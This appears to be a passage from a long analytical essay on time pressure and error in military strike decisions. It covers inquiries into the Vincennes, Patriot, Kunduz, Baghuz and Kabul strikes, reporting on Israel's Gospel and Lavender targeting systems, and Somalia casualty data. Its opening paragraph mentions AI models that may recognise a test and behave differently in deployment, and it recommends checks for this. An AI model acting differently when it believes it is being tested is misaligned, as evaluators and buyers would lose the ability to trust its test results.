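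Chupilkin's scenario is about starting a war, not choosing targets, and few real tests are so obviously tests. He does not infer that the models were deceiving anyone. But if a model can recognise a test, a defence ministry that buys it because of its test scores may find that it behaves differently in use. Chupilkin recommends running the same questions with and without cues that reveal a test, and varying the facts to see which ones change the answer.

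## Inquiries into past killings under time pressure

The best records of decisions made with real weapons, rather than in exercises or model tests, come from official inquiries into strikes that killed the wrong people. Investigators often have clock times, recordings and sworn testimony, so they can work out what each person knew and how long they had to decide.

Inquiries can also show where the time pressure came from. Time is truly short if even someone who read all the available evidence correctly would have had to decide quickly. It is only believed to be short if the deadline comes from a mistake about the facts. It is short by procedure if the deadline comes from a rule or from the way a force organises its work. Faster software might give officers more time to think when time is truly short. In the other two situations, somebody has to correct the mistake or change the procedure.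 Most cases are mixtures, so the table gives the main source of pressure in each.

| Case | Killed | Time available | Main source of the hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Truly short |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | 2 | About a minute | Believed, after a software error |
| Kunduz, 2009 | Unknown; Germany paid for 91 | 39 minutes with jets overhead | Procedure |
| Baghuz, 2019 | Disputed; 56 in the final US count | Disputed | Procedure, at least in part |
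| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | 176 | Seconds | Believed, after a radar error |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | About eight hours of watching | Believed |

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Its departure airport, Bandar Abbas, served both civilian and military aircraft. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, combines the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

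| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What people said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 900 feet, 47 miles away | The crew begins tracking the aircraft |
| 06:50 | About 6,000 feet, climbing | An operator reports a military transponder code and "F-14", an Iranian fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles away | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles; an officer tells the captain it may be a commercial aircraft |
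| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | Captain Will Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53:45 | About 12,000 feet, climbing | Soon afterwards, a petty officer reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Over 12,000 feet, climbing | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

Rogers had known about the aircraft for three minutes and 40 seconds. It was closing at about six miles a minute, it did not answer warnings, and he wanted to fire before it came much nearer than ten miles. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the consoles. He was also thinking of the USS *Stark*. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit it with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had reprimanded its captain for failing to defend it.

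Time pressure only partly explains the mistake. The petty officer who reported that the aircraft was descending had a display that showed it climbing. So did the officer who advised Rogers on air defence. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, pointed out that this officer could have settled the matter by looking at his console. Looking would have taken a second or two. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that once the petty officer was convinced he was tracking an F-14, he unconsciously made the evidence fit an attack.

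Rogers gained more than a minute by holding his fire at 20 miles, but the false reports of a descent came in during that time, so the delay brought him worse information. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how a sailor also checked the published schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

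On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, an officer watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He considered its course relative to his ship, the absence of radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two sailors on *Sides* took it for an Iranian airliner, and one remembered telling a superior, who did not remember hearing it. The comparison isn't quite fair, since *Sides* was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it, but the two crews had roughly the same few minutes.

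Decisions made with more time had also helped create the emergency. The *Vincennes* had sailed towards the gunboats after one group fired on its helicopter, and it entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. When Rogers fired, the ship was a mile from the centre line of a civilian air route. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put most of the blame on Iran for starting the fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Even by his account, someone could have made some of the relevant choices hours or weeks before the seven minutes began.

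### What Aegis displayed

To argue that people can reject good advice from machines, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. Aegis did not identify it as an airliner. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever promised that Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another, which was still up to people. Fogarty's detailed timeline never shows the system labelling the aircraft an airliner.

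Aegis accurately recorded the aircraft's position, speed and steady climb, and its transponder code, 6760. A transponder answers radio queries from the ground or from ships with several types of code, called modes. The airliner replied in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use, and Aegis never recorded a reply from it in Mode II, the military mode. This was consistent with an airliner, but an attacker could have sent the same code.

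The operator who reported an F-14 had seen a Mode II code, 1100, on a separate indicator. He had aimed the indicator at the aircraft as it took off from Bandar Abbas, then kept it pointed at the same spot for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground probably sent the code, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship.

The large screens in front of Captain Rogers showed the aircraft as a symbol with its course and speed. They could not show changes in altitude, so the crew had to read the numbers on a smaller display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The crew first classified the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and at 06:50 one of them added the label "F-14" to the symbol on the large screens. Fogarty's team could not recover the data showing what Rogers and his two main advisers had selected on their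 own consoles.

The second half of the claim is partly right. The crew acted against accurate data from the machine, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone. But the crew hardly rejected a machine's advice, since Aegis had not identified the aircraft, and the F-14 report began with an operator trusting an indicator too much. The case doesn't fit algorithm aversion or automation bias very well.

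Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, and argued that even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have been "assumed hostile", so Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe is right, the starting assumption did more harm than the misreadings. Local orders required ships to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy, and Crist had them corrected. Crowe also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy later funded a research programme on decisions under stress.

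### Alarms from a machine

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The battery's crew believed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide.

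The crew had little time to decide because the software mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. Its programmers had based the criteria for such missiles on the many types in use worldwide, and the criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder was probably faulty, and the battery had not loaded one of the codes that would have allowed a second check. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The British board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

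Waiting would probably have saved both men, but the firing crew could not know that. If the missile had been real, waiting might have killed the crew. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

Someone could have told the Patriot crew in advance how unlikely such a missile was. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days that the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same period. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If it mistook one in 1,000, it would raise 41 false alarms, about four-fifths of all its alarms. The nine missiles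 were also ballistic, a different threat from the one on the crew's screen.

Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, also pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the coalition controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it had to be American or British. Yet eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot battery shot down a second friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. This time the alarm was for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board found that the operating routine was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. It also judged that Patriot had succeeded against the nine Iraqi missiles, none of which caused any damage or deaths, so a slower routine might also have caused harm.

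Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 resembles the Tornado case. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and was expecting retaliation on 8 January 2020, when one of its air-defence units shot down the airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign its radar to north, so the departing airliner appeared to be flying in from another direction. The operator could not reach his superiors and fired without the approval he needed. A second missile hit about 25 seconds after the first.

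Ten seconds is too short for any deliberation, but the people who could have prevented the attack had hours. The government left the airspace open to airliners while its air defences were on high alert. Somebody could also have checked the radar's direction after moving it, before anything appeared on the screen.

### Emergencies by declaration

The target in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, was two fuel tankers that could not move. Taliban fighters had hijacked them on 3 September 2009, and the tankers had then got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base. The fighters got villagers to help them siphon off fuel. An informant alerted the base at about eight in the evening. The European Court of Human Rights' *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes the rest of the night in detail.

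An aircraft found the tankers at about 12.15 a.m. and left at 12.48, low on fuel. When the Germans asked for a replacement, NATO's headquarters in Afghanistan told them they could have one only if troops were in contact with the enemy. At about one o'clock, Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander, declared "troops in contact", although none were. Schmid and Zepelin reported in *Neue Vorwürfe gegen deutschen Kommandeur* that when headquarters asked what kind of contact he had, he answered, "Visual contact." Two American F-15s arrived at about 1.10 and bombed the tankers at 1.49. The dead included two brothers aged twelve and eight.

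Klein told a German parliamentary inquiry that he had hurried because he did not know how long the jets would stay, according to The Local's *Klein tells inquiry he ordered Kunduz air strike in a rush* (2010). He also said that the tankers were an acute threat and that he had no ground troops to spare. There had been an intelligence warning of an attack on the base with vehicles full of explosives. These were serious reasons to worry about the tankers, but none of them required a strike by 1.49 a.m. The jets could leave at any time, and Klein had obtained them by declaring an emergency.

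He used some of the time to check. An officer called the informant at least seven times and heard each time that only insurgents were there. But every call relied on the same man, who could have been wrong or lying each time. The video could not confirm his account either, because Taliban fighters dressed like civilians.

The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people around them, but Klein refused. A low pass would have taken very little time, so time pressure does not explain his refusal. The German prosecutor who investigated the strike argued that a warning could have defeated the lawful aim of killing the fighters. Dawn quotes a report in which Klein wrote that he had decided to destroy both the tankers and the insurgents beside them, an aim that ruled out a warning. Klein did limit the harm by rejecting the pilots' advice to use larger bombs.

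The strike at Baghuz, in eastern Syria, raises a similar question about who may declare an emergency. On 18 March 2019, during the Islamic State's last stand, an American jet bombed a crowd near a river. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the special operations unit that called in the strike could skip much of the usual review if it claimed self-defence. This included defending allied Syrian forces. According to an Air Force officer, by late 2018 the unit justified about 80 percent of its strikes this way. The newspaper also reported that the unit used a standard-definition drone camera while analysts at an air operations centre in Qatar watched the same crowd in high definition.

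The military, by contrast, maintained that allied fighters were under heavy attack and that the commander believed no civilians were in the area. It first counted 80 dead but could identify only 16 as fighters and four as civilians. In a 2022 review, General Michael Garrett counted 52 enemy fighters and four civilians killed, found no breach of the law of war, and criticised delays and gaps in the earlier inquiries. If Garrett is right about the battle, time was short. Even then, a unit that claims self-defence in four-fifths of its strikes is using the exception as its normal procedure, unless it really is in danger that often.

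Both rules had a sensible purpose, since troops under fire can't wait for a committee. But the people who want the strike also decide whether the exception applies, and saying it does lets them avoid the careful review. Tightening the ordinary review without checking these claims could push more strikes into the fast one. Software that shortens the ordinary review might reduce the temptation to claim the exception, though staff may still prefer the faster review.

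### Eight hours in Kabul

In Kabul, US forces watched a driver for about eight hours and still mistook him for an attacker. On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Three days later, US forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they expected another attacker to use. They followed one as its driver made several stops and loaded containers that they took for explosives, and they fired a missile when he parked in a courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been carrying water. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

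Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The staff had assumed from the start that the car was the bomber's, so they saw each stop it made as part of the plot. More time with the same evidence did not help, as with the outdated file behind the Minab school strike. The fear of another attack was reasonable, but the staff faced a deadline over this car only because they had mistaken it for the bomber's.

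A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss for anyone not looking. Two minutes was long enough to call off the strike, so the staff needed someone whose job at that moment was to look for children.

### An alarm that an officer doubted

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. With nuclear war at stake and only minutes to decide, he told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

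Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He weighed the alarm against the likelihood of such an attack and against a second source, which nobody had equipped the Patriot crew to do. He was also an engineer who knew the system well, and his job was to report, so he could doubt the alarm without disobeying an order to fire.

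His story is a single case that rests largely on his own memories, so it does not prove that a human being will stop a machine's error, though people often tell it as proof. He said that he was far from certain, and if the missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have looked like a catastrophic failure to do his duty. Still, his case shows that a few minutes can be enough for a good decision if the officer has some reason to question the alarm and is not the only safeguard.

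### Error, recklessness and atrocity

These cases differ in what the people responsible intended and in how long they had to decide. Someone who honestly believes that civilians are attackers, takes reasonable care, and kills them has made an error. Someone who knows there is a serious risk of killing civilians and goes ahead without good reason is reckless. Here, an atrocity means the deliberate killing of people the killers know to be defenceless.

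Time pressure can explain many errors. It can also make recklessness harder to judge, because what counts as reasonable care depends partly on how long someone had to decide. It does little to explain an intended massacre. At My Lai in Vietnam, on 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers over about four hours. They met no resistance and had time to stop for lunch. Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, understood within minutes what was happening, landed between soldiers and fleeing civilians, and got some of the civilians out.

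Officials can disagree about whether a killing was an error, reckless or intentional. Iran blamed the downing of Flight 752 on human error, while a Canadian government forensic team found no sign of premeditation but accused the Iranian authorities of recklessness. In 2021, an Ontario judge ruled in a civil case that Iran did not defend that the attack had probably been intentional. Each relied on different evidence and a different standard of proof.

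A decision not to prosecute is not a finding that nobody did anything wrong. To prove a war crime in the Kunduz case, the German prosecutor would have had to show that Klein meant to cause disproportionate civilian harm. The prosecutor closed the case because he believed Klein's account that he had expected no civilians. He also treated possible breaches of NATO's own, stricter rules as irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful. The European Court of Human Rights later found that Germany had investigated adequately. Neither decision settles whether a more careful commander would have accepted the pilots' offer of a low pass.

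### What inquiries leave out

Investigators already know the outcome of the decisions they review. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who had not, and thought they would have foreseen it. Fogarty's team could follow only one aircraft through the tapes, while Rogers was also dealing with gunboats, a jammed gun, a helicopter and an Iranian patrol plane. A report can devote a paragraph to an error that may have been one sentence among dozens on a noisy radio circuit.

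Sympathy can distort an inquiry too. Armed forces usually investigate their own people, and in Kunduz, Klein took part in some of the first interviews about the strike. The German team reached the sandbank almost eleven hours after the bombing and found no bodies. The death toll remains unknown. A few weeks after the strike, Germany's top general gave a range of 17 to 142, according to *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case* by ECCHR, the human rights group that supported the brothers' father. Witnesses may also want to protect their careers or liberty. Klein reminded the Bundestag committee that he could stay silent because of the criminal case, but chose to speak.

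Even honest witnesses can misremember. One member of the *Vincennes* crew remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but Fogarty's team found from the tapes that the airliner passed that height about 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell into the sea. Such memories also shape what officials first tell the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's early statement that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing within the corridor. Without the tapes, the first version might have stood. In the Patriot cases, the Defense Science Board often found too little data to establish the exact causes.

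The largest gap is that decisions not to fire rarely get an inquiry. The day before the *Vincennes* fired, another American ship, the USS *Halsey*, warned away an Iranian F-14. Crowe mentions this only as background. Nobody reconstructed the minutes on the *Halsey* to find out why that encounter ended well, or how close the ship came to firing. Officers often refuse or postpone strikes. Some of these decisions are wise and some harm the people the officers were protecting, but few leave a public record.

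Inquiries into mistaken strikes alone make it hard to say how much time pressure raises the risk. Suppose they find that eight of ten mistaken strikes were hurried. If 8,000 of the 10,000 strikes that year were hurried, the error rate was one in 1,000 for both hurried and unhurried strikes. If only 2,000 were hurried, the rates were one in 250 and one in 4,000, so hurried strikes went wrong sixteen times as often. The inquiries' findings would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need records of all the strikes, including how long each review took and what the force later learned about who was killed.

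## What is known of Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

No such records are public for Israel's bombing of Gaza, which began after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Most of what outsiders know about how officers approved strikes comes from anonymous Israeli soldiers and from the military's own statements. These accounts differ on how closely anyone looked at each target.

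### Places and people

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) mainly recommends places to strike. In December 2024 The Washington Post described it as software built on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets the resulting coordinates, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a list of targets ready to be struck. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

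On 2 November 2023 the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. That is about 460 a day, several times Kohavi's figure. Either the system had become much faster, or "helped" includes many targets that people had found before the war.

Six Israeli intelligence officers described the Lavender program to Abraham (2024) for *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They said the program learns the traits of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones can raise the score. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

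A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracks people already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have entered his family's home, which the air force could then bomb. The program does not assess whether anyone is a militant, so a wrong score could lead to an attack on a house with a family inside.

The division between places and people is imperfect, because estimates from the various algorithms fed into the Gospel, according to the Post. But the division affects what a reviewer can check. An analyst can compare a suspected tunnel entrance with another picture but cannot tell from a picture whether a man belongs to Hamas's armed wing. One of Abraham's sources asked whether somebody who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, should count.

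### Twenty seconds

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. gave the best-known figure, saying he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant and handled dozens of these targets a day. He checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake. B. felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The 20 seconds covered one stage of the review, since permission to bomb also depended on a separate estimate of civilian harm.

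Abraham also reports that Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 percent of the time. B. said that the number of people flagged changed constantly with the threshold for flagging someone, which officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets. The 10 percent figure came from a manual check of a random sample of several hundred people. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army approved sweeping use of the lists.

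At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours of work. The Post reports that the military's target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If 100 were on duty at a time, they could have finished the whole list in about two hours. Checks of ten minutes each would have taken them about 62 hours, and checks of an hour each a little over two weeks. The soldiers had other work, including the Gospel's targets, but a shortage of staff does not fully explain such short checks. Another of Abraham's sources said the checks were short because a junior militant did not deserve the manpower and time.

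If Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the 37,000 people it flagged, it wrongly flagged 3,700. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so this is not a death toll. If the error rate came from a sample of 300, for example, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000. The error rate probably also rose whenever officers lowered the threshold for flagging someone. The sample compared Lavender's results with the army's own idea of who belonged to Hamas, and a source who worked with Lavender's developers said their training data included civil defence workers.

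Listening for a man's voice could not catch most of these errors. It would stop an attack on a woman using a flagged phone, but not on a policeman or on a man who shared a militant's name. B. said most mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, which an officer could not have discovered by listening longer for a male voice.

B. nevertheless defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Heller could cite B.'s distrust of grieving soldiers as evidence that machines restrain vengeful soldiers, while Renic and Schwarz could cite the quotation as evidence that machines make killing easier.

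### The military's reply and two later investigations

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a reply to The Guardian, they call Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and deny that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. They also deny using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. Their directives require analysts to examine each target independently and require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

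The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", who ran the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In footage that Abraham obtained, the colonel describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He says the military used it in Gaza in May 2021, and stresses that people make the final decisions. The lecture is stronger evidence than anonymous testimony that such a tool existed, but it can't show how officers used it two years later. The IDF's reply doesn't show this either, because it sets out what the directives require and gives no review times.

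Two American newspapers, the Post and the New York Times, later investigated with more sources. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reported the New York Times team's findings.

| Account | Who gave it | Check on people whom the software flagged | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham | Six intelligence officers | For suspected junior militants, only that the target was male | About 20 seconds, from one officer |
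| The Washington Post | More than a dozen people familiar with the systems | One piece of human-derived intelligence instead of two; sometimes none, or only that the target was male | 3 minutes to 5 hours, including the Gospel's targets |
| Kingsley | More than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped vet, approve or strike targets | Varied by unit; in some, a listing in Lavender was enough | Not given |
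| IDF | Official statement | Independent examination by an analyst | Not given |

The three press accounts could all be true if they describe different units in different weeks. Some officers told Kingsley's team that they confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his part in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

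The witnesses also disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. An officer called E. told +972 Magazine that it took place only in the first week or two. If so, it was ending just as the army, according to other officers, approved sweeping use of Lavender. Another source said the list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza.

### Whether the rules mattered more than the software

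Kingsley's investigation supports a rival explanation, that the military's orders raised the death toll more than its algorithms did. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the high command let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. The limit was sometimes five civilians and rarely ten. The 7 October order also made warning shots on roofs optional. The next day, the command limited the number of civilians that strikes could endanger to a total of 500 a day, and two days later it removed that limit.

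The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, shows how much the rules could matter. When Israel bombed his home in 2014, officers first phoned two neighbours and fired a warning shot at the roof, and everyone, including al-Najjar, escaped. On 10 October 2023, while he was visiting his siblings, a jet struck without warning and killed him and 20 members of his family. Israel had known who he was for at least nine years, so it did not need Lavender to identify him.

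B. said that after the first week, the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant fell from 15 to five. This made attacks "really difficult" because officers couldn't bomb a house when the whole family was home. The limit then rose again. If he remembers correctly, the stricter limit prevented strikes even though the same software was still finding targets.

But the rules alone could not have sustained the pace. The air force used up much of its target bank within days, and B. said that Israel did not routinely track junior operatives before the war. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave the leaders the means to carry out their intent. He cites a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu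 asked why it was not 5,000 and was told that the army did not have that many approved targets. The exchange shows pressure to find more targets, but not that AI was indispensable, since Netanyahu reportedly answered that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

The two causes, looser rules and targeting software, also multiply each other's effects. Suppose an air force carries out 500 strikes that kill an average of one civilian each. If looser rules raise the average to four, 2,000 civilians die. If software instead raises the number of strikes to 5,000, 5,000 die. With both changes, 20,000 die, most of whom would have survived if only one change had been made. In Gaza, looser rules also made junior fighters into targets, which created the demand for software that could find them. The rules are therefore the more basic cause, though the software probably increased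 their effect a great deal.

A fixed limit can also replace moral judgement. Abraham's sources said that officers applied the limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths to every suspected junior militant without weighing his importance against the expected harm. The IDF denies this. If the sources are right, a longer review of each file would not have restored that judgement unless officers were also free to decide that 15 deaths were too many.

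### The estimate and the wait

To apply the limit, officers had to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. According to Kingsley, they often took the number of people who had lived in a building before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have fled, judging by mobile phone activity. Sixteen people had lived in the Malaka family's house in Gaza City before the war, so if a quarter of the neighbourhood's residents remained, this method would give an estimate of four occupants. But dozens of relatives had moved in. When Israel bombed the house on 16 November 2023, 52 people were inside, and two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel.

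Several officers told Kingsley's team that hours often passed between this estimate and the bombing, because there were so many attacks. In one case nobody had checked on the target, a money changer, for seven hours. He had left, and the bomb killed two women. One of Abraham's sources described a man they had located at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., by which time he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Saving minutes on the approval achieved little if the bombing came seven hours later, and there would have been plenty of time to check the target again.

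Sources told +972 Magazine that the army also stopped checking who had been killed in strikes on junior targets, again to save time. Officers therefore had no way to learn whether the 10 percent error rate or the civilian estimates were accurate.

### What anonymous testimony can show

Later evidence includes new testimony but no public log of target reviews. The Associated Press found that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI's AI nearly 200 times as much as before the war, according to Fortune (2025). That figure measures computing use and is little evidence of how anyone checked a target. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a film named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It uses earlier reporting and testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary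 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The IDF disputes the film's allegations, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026).

Official findings have dealt with individual incidents. In August 2026 military lawyers ruled on five of them, ordering criminal investigations into two and closing the cases over strikes on two aid organisations, according to *IDF reveals Gaza investigation findings, criminal probes announced* (Shoval, 2026). No official inquiry into Lavender or the Gospel appears to be public. In 2024 the IDF told The New York Times that a panel was examining hundreds of strikes. The panel's files might contain some of the missing evidence.

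The witnesses have good reason to hide their names. According to *Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), Netanyahu ordered the investigation and prosecution of the soldiers in the film. But anonymity makes it hard to tell how independent the accounts are. The 16 people who described Lavender to Kingsley's team can't all be among Abraham's six, but the three who said that a listing was enough could be. In that case the second report would add little independent evidence, as with the repeated calls to one informant in Kunduz.

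In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast interview, Abraham says that he usually seeks out his sources and wants at least three for a claim that rests on testimony alone. Some sources feel guilty, while others see nothing wrong with what they did, so they don't all share a motive to make the army look bad. But he looks for evidence of war crimes, so officers who spent an hour on each file may be less likely to appear in his articles. Israel's military censor reviews the articles before publication, and the law forbids the magazine from revealing what the censor removed.

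Several of Abraham's sources and one of the Post's describe officers checking only whether a target was male. Their testimony is good evidence that some officers did this for some period. The figure of 20 seconds per review is weaker evidence because it is one man's estimate of his own habit. Neither can establish the average review time or the share of strikes approved that quickly.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the military's systems. The most useful records would be when each file reached an analyst, when it was open on a screen, when it received a decision, and what threshold applied that day. Auditors would also need the directives, the original accuracy sample, and the times of the last location check and the strike. The Post reports that analysts could click through to the intelligence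 behind a prediction. If the software logged those clicks, auditors could see how often analysts opened that intelligence. They would need the click records as well as the times, because a file can stay open while the analyst works on something else.

The number of recommendations that analysts rejected would also help show whether their review caught Lavender's errors. If Lavender wrongly marked 100 of every 1,000 people it identified and analysts rejected only five of the 1,000, they approved at least 95 of the errors, however long they took.

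## The US record in Somalia and Iran

The United States has not published its records of target reviews either. In Somalia, however, outsiders can compare strikes before and after AI was introduced. American forces had been attacking al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, for about a decade when they brought Project Maven's computer vision to Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. The date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi (2026) used that date to divide the records of Airwars, a London group that counts civilian casualties, in an investigation for The Intercept titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

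### Two years before and two years after

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures. The deaths per strike and the ratios are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
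| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | Over 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians instead of 79. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect the higher rate.

The rise in strikes is too large to be due to chance, but the rise in harm per strike could be. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes caused harm ("1 in 7"), compared with about 31 of the 153 later ones ("1 in 5"). If the true risk had not changed, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in four.

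The totals also depend on what counts as an American strike. An older Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, lists at least 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The new comparison lists 104 in only four years, so it probably includes strikes that the older total left out. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019, so the organisation doing the counting changed about halfway through the later period. Civilian counts also leave out some serious mistakes, such as a US strike in Somalia in September 2016 that killed up to 22 friendly troops.

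### Why the comparison can't isolate AI

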